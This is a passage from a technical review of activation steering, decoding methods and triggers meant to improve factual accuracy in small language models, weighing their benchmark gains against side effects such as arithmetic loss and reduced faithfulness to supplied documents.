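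With the layer fixed, the benchmarks decide which strengths are allowed. For each strength, Raj measured the change in accuracy on about 1,500 questions per benchmark and estimated its uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the questions at random many times and recalculating the change each time. The quantity that counts is the lower confidence bound $L_k$, a pessimistic estimate of the change on benchmark $k$. A strength is feasible at budget ε if even the worst of the three bounds stays within it:

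$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

Suppose that at some strength the bounds are −2.1 points on MMLU, −1.9 on ARC-Challenge and −1.0 on HellaSwag. The worst bound, −2.1, is above −3 but below −1, so the strength passes the 3-point budget and fails the 1-point budget. HellaSwag alone would just have passed the 1-point budget, but a good result on one benchmark can't make up for a bad one on another. This matters in practice because MMLU often set the limit for Llama 3.1, while HellaSwag often set it for the other three models.

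Raj chose the feasible strength that changed the behaviour most. Zero is always feasible, so the procedure can result in no steering.

A steering strength can fail a tight budget even if it doesn't make the model less accurate. If steering turns 60 of 1,500 right answers wrong and corrects 60 wrong ones, the measured change is zero. But with that many answers changing, the lower bound on the change would be between −1.2 and −1.4 points, so the strength would fail the 1-point budget. Raj acknowledges that the strictest budget is sensitive to sampling error in this way.

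### What held up on new questions

Choosing a strength by its results on one set of questions favours settings that did well on that set by chance. Raj therefore fixed every chosen layer and strength and retested them on new questions, without replacing any that failed. A setting passed if the behaviour still moved in the intended direction, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, and if the loss on each of the three benchmarks again stayed within the limit.

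Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 combinations for each budget:

| Budget | Combinations steered | Behaviour confirmed | Benchmarks confirmed | Both confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

The percentages include only the combinations that Raj steered, which makes the 1-point budget look better than it is. Under that budget, the procedure left 32 of the 56 combinations unsteered. Only 9 of the 56, or 16%, ended with a confirmed intervention, compared with 71% under the 3-point budget.

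Across the 109 distinct settings, steering moved the probability of the target answer by almost the same amount on the new questions (12.4 points on average) as during selection (12.5 points). Under the 1-point limit on capability loss, nearly all of the failures were on the protected benchmarks. Some of these failures are probably due to chance. The procedure picks the most effective strength that passes, which is often close to the limit, so a fresh sample of questions can easily push the loss past it. The retest also used fewer ARC-Challenge questions (1,172 instead of 1,418), which makes the lower bound slightly more pessimistic.

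So a 3-point limit on capability loss is workable for CAA on these models, but a 1-point limit mostly isn't, at least with benchmarks of this size. A 3-point loss can still be large, since several of the factual gains described in earlier sections are no larger than that.

### Would any vector have done the same?

Raj ran the random-direction control that ITI had passed and two stricter ones. At each of the 109 settings, Raj compared the real vector with 20 substitute vectors for each control. The table gives the substitutes' average effect on the target behaviour and the share of settings at which the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its substitutes. Both columns pool results from the four models.

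| Substitute vector | Average effect (points) | Real vector clearly better (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction, same length | 0.1 | 96 |
| Average of the same pairs, with positive and negative swapped at random | 0.1 | 72.5 |
| Random direction, scaled to disturb unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does | 0.3 | 84 |

The real vectors averaged 12.4 points, so the direction clearly matters. Vectors from swapped pairs are probably the hardest comparison because they still contain some of the original direction. If most pairs differ in a similar way, randomly flipping the signs of their differences will leave a remainder along that shared direction, and scaling the vector back to full length enlarges it. The vector then has the intended effect in some draws and the opposite effect in others, so the average is near zero but the spread is wide.

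These comparisons cover only the target behaviour. They don't show whether a random vector of the same size would have harmed the model's other abilities as much, so it is unclear how much of the harm comes from the behaviour's direction and how much from adding any vector of that size.

### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on two measures that the limit did not cover. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.24 points on average, more than three times the loss allowed on the covered benchmarks. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.63%.

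Raj measured the average arithmetic loss of 10 points on only 64 GSM8K problems, so it amounts to six or seven problems. In 14 of the 56 conditions, the confidence interval was entirely below zero. In the other 42 it included zero, but with so few problems the true loss could be considerable or zero. The average also pools all seven behaviours and both steering directions, so it doesn't show that steering a model away from hallucination lowers its arithmetic accuracy by 10 points.

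Still, stronger steering tended to come with larger losses, which suggests that the losses were not only noise. Raj measured steering strength as the length of the added vector relative to the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. The rank correlation between this relative strength and the loss on GSM8K was 0.57, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation with the damage to next-word prediction on WikiText-2 was 0.82. Including GSM8K among the protected benchmarks would therefore probably have led to weaker settings.

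Like ITI, CAA acts at every generated token. This could explain why arithmetic gets worse while the multiple-choice scores hold steady, since MMLU and ARC-Challenge only require the model to choose a letter.

Measuring perplexity would have given little warning of the loss in arithmetic. Perplexity rose by 6.63% on average, less than a quarter of the rise ITI caused in LLaMA-7B, while arithmetic performance fell substantially on average.

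### Hallucination in multiple choice and in free text

For factual accuracy, the most relevant experiment is the one in which Raj applied the hallucination vectors, with no further tuning, to 150 TruthfulQA questions with one true and one false option. The table shows how far the average probability moved in the intended direction, in percentage points:

| Model | Steered away from hallucination | Steered towards it |
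|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | −1.8 | 3.7 |

The vector changed truthfulness in the intended direction in seven of the eight conditions, and all seven confidence intervals exclude zero. Four of the eight conditions were designed to make the model less truthful. In the other four, which are the ones relevant to improving accuracy, the vector helped three models and had no detectable effect on Qwen2.5, whose interval runs from −4.5 to 0.7 points.

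The transfer is evidence that the vector captures something beyond the questions it came from, though that may not be the difference between true and false answers. In both of the Marauder's Map questions that Panickssery and colleagues print, the right answer denies what the question suggests, and many TruthfulQA questions also invite the model to accept a popular falsehood. A vector that only made the model more likely to contradict the question could improve both scores. It would not help the model give the population of a town, and it could do harm if it led the model to dispute a sound question.

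The benefit disappeared when the models wrote their own answers. Raj gave each model 24 hallucination prompts and had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger commercial model, rate the answers from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more hallucination. Raj did not tell it which model or setting had produced each answer. The unmodified models averaged 1.86. Steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the average to about 2.08.

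The same procedure worked for sycophancy. Subtracting the vector lowered the score from 2.29 to 1.35, and adding it raised the score to 2.77, so the test can detect changes in both directions. For refusal, subtracting the vector lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding it also lowered the score, to 2.51.

One explanation is that sycophancy is a manner of answering, which adding a constant vector can change, whereas avoiding hallucination requires the right fact. In multiple choice, the true answer is already in the prompt, and the vector only has to make the model more likely to choose it. In free text, the model has to produce the answer, and the vector contains no facts about the town or the war in question. If steering also disturbs the model a little, as the GSM8K and perplexity results suggest, the model will make more mistakes whichever direction it is steered. Raj could test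 this by giving the judge answers written under random vectors of the same size. If those also scored about 2.08, the disturbance alone would account for the result.

The scores may understate the harm, because some answers were still unfinished at the 4,096-token limit, and Raj removed those prompts from the comparison for that model. For Llama 3.1, this happened on 5 of the 24 prompts when the vector pushed it towards hallucination. The setting had stayed within the limit on capability loss, but that loss was measured on three multiple-choice benchmarks, which can't show whether a model is able to stop writing.

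The rise to 2.08 is not well established. It is a difference of 0.22 on a five-step scale, from a small set of prompts. Raj did not compare the judge's ratings with human ones, and a judge model can miss factual errors, as GPT-4 did when it praised DoLa's impossible count of the atoms in a grain of salt. The 2023 ratings for Llama 2 7B Chat also went the other way, with less hallucination after subtraction. Both results could be right, since Raj's average includes three newer models. This is a preprint by a single author, and a replication by another group would be valuable before anyone relies on the exact figures. The experiment does undermine the assumption that a multiple-choice gain will show up in a model's writing.

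### Why a vector can backfire on single questions

These results are all averages over questions, and steering vectors are much less dependable on individual questions. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that a vector's effect varies widely from one input to the next, even among questions like those used to build it. For some behaviours, reasonable changes to the prompt stopped the vector from working.

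Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often CAA has the opposite of its intended effect. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's personality, attitudes and potentially dangerous behaviours. For each question, they compared the gap between the logits of the two answers with and without steering. The vector moved the gap in the wrong direction in about a third of cases. The share ranged from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst.

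This differs from the harm rate defined earlier because a logit gap can shrink without changing which answer is ahead. Fewer than a third of the answers would therefore flip, but every shift in the wrong direction brings the model closer to a wrong answer.

The cause seems to lie in the averaging. Imagine that activations have only two dimensions and that the vector comes from three questions:

| Question | Its own difference | Cosine with the average |
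|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 0.89 |
| 2 | (4, 2) | 1.00 |
| 3 | (−2, 1) | −0.60 |

The average of the three differences is (2, 1). The cosine measures how closely the direction of a question's own difference matches that of the average, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for the opposite. If each question's difference shows which way its activations need to move, adding (2, 1) helps on questions 1 and 2 and hurts on question 3, but the average effect is still positive.

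Braun and colleagues found this pattern in the real activations. The individual differences pointed in similar directions in the sets where steering worked best, but were scattered in the worst sets, where many were nearly perpendicular to the steering vector. When the differences agreed more in direction, steering had a larger average effect and moved fewer questions the wrong way.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis by the same first author, compares the length of the steering vector with the lengths of the differences averaged to make it. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, and the average is shorter. In the most steerable sets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. The lengths of the individual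 differences, relative to their mean, varied about equally in more and less steerable sets. This suggests that the main problem is the direction and not the strength. Choosing a different positive strength for each question would not help question 3, although not steering it would.

How well the two kinds of answer separate along the steering vector also predicts success. Braun and colleagues projected the activations onto the line between the two averages and calculated

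$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where μ is the mean of each group along the line and σ its standard deviation. If the groups form bell curves of equal width, they overlap by about 5% when $d'$ is 4 and by about 62% when it is 1. With so much overlap, an activation's position on the line reveals little about which answer the model is giving, so moving it along the line may not change the answer.

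Braun also found directions that completely separated the groups even in a set where steering worked poorly. This separation means little because each set had 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, where some direction will almost always separate any two groups of that size.

Both measures take little compute, because they need only the activations that CAA has already recorded. A developer could calculate them before running any benchmark and drop a vector if the activation differences used to make it point in inconsistent directions. The measures predict which behaviours are hard to steer, but they don't identify the questions on which a vector will fail.

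It is also uncertain whether agreement itself makes steering reliable. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some of which began with an instruction or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. These additions made the individual differences agree more closely, but for every kind of prompt, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on 29% to 43% of the test questions. A likely reason is that the same instruction precedes every question, so it adds the same component to every difference but no information about the question itself. Braun describes the findings as correlational and suggests that agreement and reliability may both result from the model representing a behaviour along one consistent direction.

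The thesis and the paper share their data, method and model, so they don't confirm each other independently. Neither includes CAA's hallucination questions, but the explanation fits hallucination well. A model can hallucinate because it accepts a false premise, confuses two similar names or has never learned the fact, and there is no obvious reason a single direction should correct all of these. Raj reports only average probabilities for the hallucination vectors, so we don't know how many correct answers the vectors turn into wrong ones.

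## When the model's memory and a supplied document disagree

Most of the tests so far asked models to answer from memory, but many people put a manual, a contract or a search result in a small model's prompt and ask questions about it. An intervention that makes a model rely more on what it learned in training could also make it ignore a document that corrects it. Making the model rely more on the document may instead lead it to repeat the document's mistakes.

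### Factuality methods and documents that contradict memory

In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether methods meant to improve factual accuracy make the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat less faithful to their prompts. Besides ITI and DoLa, they tested ICD, which subtracts the predictions of a copy of the model fine-tuned to hallucinate, and TruthX, which uses a trained network to separate the model's activations into meaning and truthfulness parts and then edits the truthfulness part. ICD and TruthX leave the main model's weights unchanged but require training a second network first.

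They measured factual accuracy with TruthfulQA and FActScore, which splits a long answer into single claims and checks each one. They measured context-faithfulness with MQuAKE, a set of questions that combine several facts, and put false replacements for some of the facts in the prompt. One question asks for the official language of the country where the spouse of the creator of the wrestling programme WWE Velocity is a citizen. According to the prompt, Stan Lee created the programme and the official language of the United States is German. Stan Lee's wife is a US citizen in the dataset, so the expected answer is German.

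The prompt also held 3, 5 or 10 solved examples. In one version with ten examples, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Under a separate procedure called MeLLo, the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers each from memory, and changes an answer if a retrieved fact contradicts it. The table gives results for the 7B model, in percent:

| Method | MC1 | MC2 | FActScore | Edited facts, 3 examples | Edited facts, 10 examples | Edited facts, 10 with reasoning | Edited facts, MeLLo |
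|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 37.6 | 54.6 | 63.8 | 68.5 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 54.5 |
| DoLa | 32.9 | 60.8 | 61.3 | 52.3 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 39.4 |
| ICD | 46.3 | 69.1 | 66.3 | 50.1 | 64.9 | 60.5 | 29.8 |
| ITI | 37.0 | 54.7 | 62.4 | 51.9 | 67.5 | 65.7 | 31.5 |
| TruthX | 54.2 | 73.9 | 65.3 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 26.5 | 22.6 |

ICD and TruthX improved all three factual scores, but ITI barely changed the TruthfulQA scores, and DoLa raised MC2 while lowering MC1 and FActScore. Bi and colleagues followed the original evaluation settings, so DoLa's higher MC2 may again come from scoring answers without the softmax.

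Every method made the model worse at using the edited facts. When MeLLo wasn't used, DoLa, ICD and ITI each lowered its score by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the prompt, and TruthX lowered it by 42 to 56. The 13B model lost 12 to 23 points with the four methods tried on it, so its larger size helped little.

Bi and colleagues' abstract puts the largest fall at 69.7%, but no result in their tables matches that figure. The closest is TruthX's fall from 82.5% to 26.5%, a loss of 56 points, or 67.9% in relative terms. The 69.7% must be relative too, since no score fell by more than 56 points. It describes the worst method in the worst setting. In the same setting, ITI lost 16.8 points, about a fifth of the unmodified model's score.

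The MQuAKE edits are deliberately false, so a model that correctly answers "English" to the question about WWE Velocity is marked wrong. This is a reasonable way to simulate a document with newer information, but the test can't distinguish a model that ignores documents in general from one that rejects a document because it is false. Bi and colleagues give the example of a model that remembers Donald Trump as president and a document that names Joe Biden, and they treat "Trump" as the error. The same answer would now be correct, since Trump returned to office in January 2025.

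### Stronger memory, or a disturbed model?

Bi and colleagues attribute the losses to overconfidence, arguing that the methods strengthen what the model remembers and so make it harder to displace with new information. To test this, they used 2,000 questions and compared the probabilities of the tokens that distinguish the document's answer from the remembered one. If the document's answer is "United States" and the remembered one is "United Kingdom", they compare "States" with "Kingdom", since both answers share "United".

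With the document in the prompt, the unmodified 7B model gave the document's token a probability 33.6 points higher than the remembered token's, on average. All four methods lowered the probability of the document's token and raised that of the remembered one. Three of them narrowed the gap to between 7.7 and 23.9 points, while TruthX reversed it, putting the remembered token 7.6 points ahead.

This is good evidence that TruthX pushes the model towards its memory. The smaller shifts could have another cause. If an intervention only makes the model's predictions less certain, probability will move from the most likely token to the alternatives, and the remembered answer is the most obvious alternative. The gap would then shrink even if the intervention did not strengthen memory. Reduced certainty alone can't put the second most likely token ahead, so it doesn't explain the TruthX result.

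The other results could also reflect a general disturbance to the model. With ten examples and no written reasoning, ITI lost 13.8 points, DoLa 14.8 and ICD 16.4, although only ICD had clearly improved TruthfulQA. If stronger factual recall caused the losses, one would expect ITI to have lost much less, since it had no clear gain on TruthfulQA. Bi and colleagues also tested two versions of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned to say when they don't know something. Such training shouldn't make a model more likely to answer from memory, yet these versions scored 48.9% and 56.2% with ten examples, well below DoLa's 66.5% and ITI's 67.5%.

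MQuAKE requires several steps of reasoning and an answer in the demonstrated format, and a model disrupted by an intervention could fail at either. In one of the printed failures, the model answers "German, based on the provided context", then calls this incorrect and answers "English" without following the format. Bi and colleagues count such answers as unfaithful, but they don't report how often each kind of failure occurred. Asking the model to write out its reasoning raised the unmodified model's score from 81.3% to 82.5% but lowered the score with every intervention. Bi and colleagues suggest that the extra steps give the model more chances to recall the old facts, but longer answers also give it more chances to make other mistakes.

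They used MeLLo partly to rule out errors of multi-step reasoning, because it checks one fact at a time. But the model still has to reason through a long sequence of sub-questions, provisional answers and comparisons. A simpler control would be to ask the same multi-step questions with the true facts in the prompt. If ITI still lowered the score by 14 points, conflict with memory couldn't be the main cause. Applying random vectors of the same size, as Li and colleagues did on TruthfulQA, would also help test this.

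Whichever explanation is right, adding one of these methods to a model that answers questions about documents will probably make it use those documents less well. TruthfulQA does not measure this decline, and the model with the best TruthfulQA score in the table was also the worst at using the prompt.

### Context-aware decoding

If a model relies too much on memory, a decoder can subtract the memory's influence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) proposed context-aware decoding (CAD) in *Trusting Your Evidence* after noticing that LLaMA could ignore a supplied document. In their example, the document listed Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but when asked how many times Argentina had won, the model answered "Two".

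CAD runs the model twice for every token, once with the document $c$ and the question $x$ and once with the question alone. It then favours tokens that the document made more probable:

$$\tilde p(y) \;\propto\; p(y \mid c, x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid c, x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Both predictions also depend on the answer written so far, which the formula leaves out. The equivalent calculation on logits is

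$$\tilde p(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,z(y \mid c,x) - \alpha\, z(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here α sets the strength of the contrast, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding with the document. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions where the document contradicts the model's memory. Running the model twice adds a lot of computation.

CAD suits summarisation well because the document determines what a correct summary may contain. With GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model that predates LLaMA, CAD raised an automatic score for factual consistency from 80.5 to 87.5 on one collection of news articles and from 54.0 to 65.1 on another.

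For questions, Shi and colleagues used three tests. In the ordinary version of Natural Questions, the prompt includes a document with the right answer. NQ-Swap uses the same questions but replaces the answer in the document with a random name of the same kind. MemoTrap asks the model to finish a proverb with an unusual word, such as "early" after "Better late than". The two small models in their main results scored as follows, in percent:

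| Model | Natural Questions | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 31.9 → 39.9 | 19.1 → 41.2 | 22.5 → 47.3 |
| FLAN-T5 3B | 81.8 → 80.3 | 71.4 → 73.3 | 69.2 → 72.2 |

GPT-Neo's factual accuracy improved by 8 points when the documents were correct. Its score rose more on NQ-Swap, but that test counts the false name swapped into the document as the right answer, so the gain means GPT-Neo copied false names more often. FLAN-T5 changed little because its training had included Natural Questions, so it was already good at taking answers from such documents.

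### How a wrong date wins

Suppose someone asks what year people first landed on the Moon and supplies a document that misprints 1969 as 1968. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that each year is one token and that the model considers only these two.

| Token | Without the document | With the document | CAD, α = 0.5 | CAD, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 1968 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

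The misprint lowers the model's probability for 1969 from 0.80 to 0.55, but with ordinary decoding the model still answers 1969. With α = 1, the score of 1969 is 0.55² / 0.80, or 0.38, and the score of 1968 is 0.45² / 0.20, or 1.01. After normalisation, 1968, the wrong year, has 73% of the probability. If the document were right and the memory wrong, the same calculation would correct the error.

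Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, a different group from the developers of FLORAIN, explain this with log-odds. Let $\ell$ be the logarithm of the right token's probability divided by the wrong token's. Then

$$\ell_{\text{CAD}} = \ell_{\text{doc}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{doc}} - \ell_{\text{mem}})$$

In the Moon example, $\ell_{\text{mem}}$ is 1.39 and $\ell_{\text{doc}}$ is 0.20. The misprint lowers the log-odds by about 1.19, and CAD lowers them again by α times that amount, so any α above about 0.17 turns the right answer into a wrong one. Raising α further keeps lowering the log-odds, without limit. The same applies to the token that ends an answer, so CAD can also make answers stop too early or run on.

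Making the strength adaptive doesn't necessarily help. A later variant, AdaCAD, sets α by how much the document changes the model's prediction, so it favors the document most strongly where the document and the model's memory disagree most, whichever is right.

Jiang and colleagues collected facts that each model gave correctly under three wordings of the question, then supplied a document with a different answer. With the document, exact-match accuracy on these questions was below 6%. Their own decoder raised it only to between 16% and 33%, depending on the model. It compares the probability of the top token with and without the document. If the document has made the model more confident, the decoder shifts the prediction further in the direction the document moved it, and otherwise it blends the two predictions. But a clearly written false document can make a model very confident, so confidence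 is a poor guide to which answer is correct.

A true document can also cause this kind of error. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Ministral 3 8B and other models on questions that each model already answered correctly. One question was when the United States normalised relations with China (1 January 1979), and the added passage mentioned a major announcement in 1978. With the passage in the prompt, the answer changed to "1978" under ordinary decoding, and CAD did not correct it.

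In another example, CAD caused the error. The question was who played Dumbledore, the headmaster in the Harry Potter films, after the first actor died. The passage contained the correct answer, Michael Gambon. The model answered correctly both with and without the passage, but with CAD it named Richard Harris, the first actor.

A likely reason is that the model was already nearly certain of Gambon, so the passage could hardly raise his probability, while the mention of a first actor raised Harris's from almost nothing. If a passage raises one token's probability from 0.95 to 0.96 and another's from 0.0001 to 0.01, CAD with α = 1 scores the first at 0.97 and the second at 1.00. The CAD formula has no plausibility threshold like DoLa's, which would have excluded the second token.

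Tao and Agrawal propose a decoder that ignores the document when the model's predictions with and without it are similar and the model is confident without it. Compared with CAD, it raised accuracy across their three controlled sets by 27.6 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 25.9 on Ministral. The Ministral figure is more reliable because they chose the thresholds on the Llama test questions.

However, the decoder helped little with distracting passages in a smaller sample of 100 questions that the model hadn't necessarily answered correctly beforehand. Llama scored 50% without a passage, 29% with a distracting passage, and 31% with a distracting passage and the new decoder. This is understandable because the decoder discards a passage only when it barely changes the prediction, and a good distractor changes it a lot. Huang recommends testing such methods on correct passages, misleading passages,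 and passages that omit the answer, so that sensitivity to a document isn't mistaken for reliability.

### Steering towards the document

Steering can push a model towards the document as well. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, did this with five methods on four small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B, all in their instruction-tuned versions. They were less interested in whether steering works than in whether it changes only what it is supposed to change, a property they call specificity. They distinguish three kinds:

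- General specificity means that unrelated abilities survive. They measured it with MMLU, GSM8K and the fluency of ordinary answers.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour survives. A model steered to follow documents should still answer from memory when it has no document.
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives under unfamiliar conditions. Here the condition was a document on the right topic that doesn't answer the question.

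None of the 12 earlier steering studies and benchmarks in their overview tested robust specificity. Most measured only fluency or benchmark scores.

Goyal and Daumé took their questions from NQ-Swap. One question is who won the American college basketball championship in 1994. The correct answer is the Arkansas Razorbacks, but the "updated" document gives the Duke Blue Devils. The distractor, which Goyal and Daumé wrote themselves, is about the Kentucky Wildcats winning in 1996. They used 256 examples for training and 100 for validation. Positive examples paired a question and its updated document with the document's answer, while negative examples paired the same input with the original answer. They also added positive examples that paired a question without a document with the original answer, to train the method not to override the model's memory when no document is supplied.

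Two of the methods, the difference between average activations and the weights of a linear probe, appeared earlier in similar forms. A third, the supervised steering vector, is trained by gradient descent so that adding it makes the wanted answers more probable. ReFT-r1 combines this with a probe, so that the amount added depends on the current activations. The last, partial orthogonalisation, finds one direction for the behaviour to change and another for the behaviour to keep, subtracts part of their overlap from the first, and then removes the resulting direction from the activations.

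Goyal and Daumé chose the layer, token position and strength on validation questions, balancing use of the document against performance without one. Each test used 500 questions, and they averaged the results over three runs. The table shows the unsteered score followed by the range across the five methods, in percent. The first column is the share of answers that match the false document, and the next two are the share that match the original answer.

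| Model | False document | No document | Distractor | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 → 52–57 | 49 → 43–52 | 46 → 21–25 | 55 → 28–62 | 45 → 28–48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55 → 76–82 | 42 → 39–47 | 25 → 1–8 | 62 → 58–63 | 19 → 15–22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52 → 60–67 | 32 → 25–32 | 22 → 4–8 | 49 → 44–53 | 31 → 30–35 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55 → 63–69 | 18 → 14–20 | 14 → 1–4 | 29 → 20–28 | 0 → 0 |

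Steering made every model follow the false document more often, by 8 to 27 points. Accuracy with that document fell by 10 to 25 points, and three of the four models almost never gave the right answer. Without a document, accuracy changed by at most 7 points in either direction.

Qwen2.5 7B with ReFT-r1 is the clearest case. It answered 47% of the questions correctly without a document and 1% with the distractor. Steering explains only part of this drop, since the unsteered model also fell from 42% to 25%. Unsteered Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 49% to 46%, but once steered, it lost about half of its accuracy with distractors.

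### How well did the ordinary benchmarks hold?

The supervised steering vector caused the largest benchmark losses, lowering Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 27 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K. The other methods mostly stayed within a few points of the unsteered scores, and Goyal and Daumé conclude that general abilities largely survive. However, 6 of the 20 combinations of model and method lost more than 3 points on MMLU, which would exceed Raj's limit, though that count does not account for sampling error.

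The GSM8K results are weaker evidence than they look. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 45% here without steering, while Yu and colleagues measured 77.2% for the same model, so something in the prompt or the grading lowered its score and could also hide some of the harm from steering. Gemma scored zero without steering, so its results can't show any harm.

Fluency scores sometimes showed harm that the benchmarks missed. Goyal and Daumé describe their fluency score as the inverse of perplexity, but the values appear to be perplexity with a minus sign. If so, ReFT-r1 raised the perplexity of Qwen's answers from 3.8 to 14.8, while Qwen's MMLU score rose by a point and its GSM8K score fell by three. Fluency was not a reliable sign of how well the model handled distractors, though. The difference in average activations made Qwen's answers slightly more fluent by this measure but lowered its accuracy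 with distractors from 25% to 4%.

In separate experiments on refusals, Goyal and Daumé found the same pattern: behaviour that survived steering under familiar conditions deteriorated under unfamiliar ones.

### Learning to copy

The training examples probably explain much of the failure with distractors. Every document in the training prompts contained the wanted answer. The added examples taught the methods to use memory when there was no document, but none included a document that the model should ignore. A vector that made the model copy whatever name appeared in the prompt would have fitted the training data perfectly. It would also have made the model answer "Duke" for 1994 when given the false document and "Kentucky" when given the distractor.

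Goyal and Daumé could check this by adding distractors to the training examples and then testing with a different kind of irrelevant document. If accuracy recovered only on the kind used in training, the vector would have learned to recognise that kind and little else. They doubt that such tuning would generalise in the refusal experiments, and it may not generalise here either.

Their tests also don't include a correct document. When the document was false, following it more closely made the answers less true, and when it was irrelevant, the steered models gave fewer right answers. The results show a gain in context-faithfulness but no gain in factual correctness. CAD's improvement on the ordinary version of Natural Questions suggests that steering might also help when the document is right. Goyal and Daumé already have the original documents needed to test this.

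Distractors matter in practice because search systems often return passages that are on topic but don't contain the answer. It is still unclear how the steered models failed on them, because Goyal and Daumé report only how often the answer matched the original one. A model that copied "Kentucky" got the same zero as one that replied that the document doesn't name the 1994 champion, though the second reply would be correct for someone who wants answers only from the supplied document.

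## Intervening only on selected tokens or questions

Most of the methods described so far act on every question. The main proposed remedy for their side effects is a trigger, a rule that limits the intervention to selected tokens or questions.

A trigger also misses some errors, so it is worth using only if it prevents more spoiled answers than the corrections it loses. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and an intervention corrects a quarter of the wrong answers and spoils a tenth of the right ones. Applied to all 100 questions, it corrects 10 answers and spoils 6, a net gain of 4. If a trigger selects half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, the intervention corrects 5 and spoils 0.6 on average, a net gain of 4.4. If the trigger selects only 30% of the wrong answers, the net gain falls to 2.4, which is worse than intervening on every question.

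### LITO: five strengths and a classifier

*Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* (Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2 7B Chat needed different ITI strengths to answer different questions correctly. No strength worked for one question, about what flag is red with a gold star.

The LITO method has the model answer each question five times, with ITI strengths of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. For each answer, it records the model's confidence (the geometric mean of the token probabilities) and the average of the last layer's vectors over the answer's tokens. A small recurrent network (an LSTM) takes the five averages in order of strength and estimates how likely each answer is to be right. LITO then returns the answer with the highest confidence among those rated above 50%, or "I have no comment" if there are none.

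LITO never returns the unmodified model's answer, because all five of its candidate answers are generated with a nonzero intervention strength. It also takes five times as long as ITI and needs a lot of preparation. For most datasets, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used about 1,000 questions to fit ITI's probes and 3,000 more to train the LSTM.

The table gives truthfulness-accuracy (TA) scores for the two 7B models, in percent. The TA score is the geometric mean of the share of questions answered correctly and the share either answered correctly or declined. The confidence threshold is a simpler rule that takes the most confident of the five answers and declines if its confidence is 0.6 or lower.

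| Model | Dataset | Unmodified | ITI, best strength | Confidence threshold | LITO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Natural Questions | 29.2 | 31.7 | 33.5 | 38.8 |
| | SciQ (science) | 65.4 | 66.1 | 65.8 | 66.2 |
| | TriviaQA | 70.0 | 70.7 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| | TruthfulQA | 45.1 | 49.9 | 49.4 | 49.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | Natural Questions | 30.0 | 30.3 | 35.0 | 36.2 |
| | SciQ | 61.7 | 61.4 | 62.7 | 61.9 |
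| | TriviaQA | 67.7 | 68.3 | 72.5 | 72.0 |
| | TruthfulQA | 43.1 | 41.5 | 40.9 | 45.0 |

LITO had a higher TA score than the unmodified model in every row, but a model can raise this score without answering more questions correctly. A model that gets 30 of 100 questions right and 70 wrong would raise its score from 30% to 49% by declining to answer 50 of the questions it had got wrong. LITO's gains seem to be mostly of this kind, because Fatahi Bayat and colleagues write that it trades some accuracy for truthfulness. If the LSTM were good at finding the right strength for each question, accuracy should have risen above that of any fixed strength.

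The classifier is fairly weak. It judged 71.9% of Llama 2's answers on Natural Questions correctly, but a classifier that called every answer wrong would have been correct at least 68% of the time. This is because accuracy can't exceed the TA score, and ITI's best TA score there was 31.7%, so at most about 32% of the answers were right at any intervention strength.

The TruthfulQA results are also unstable. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues ran a second experiment with steering directions from another method, representation engineering. In that experiment, LITO lowered Llama 2's TruthfulQA score from 42.6% to 39.1%. The unmodified model had scored 45.1% in the first experiment, 2.5 points higher than in the second.

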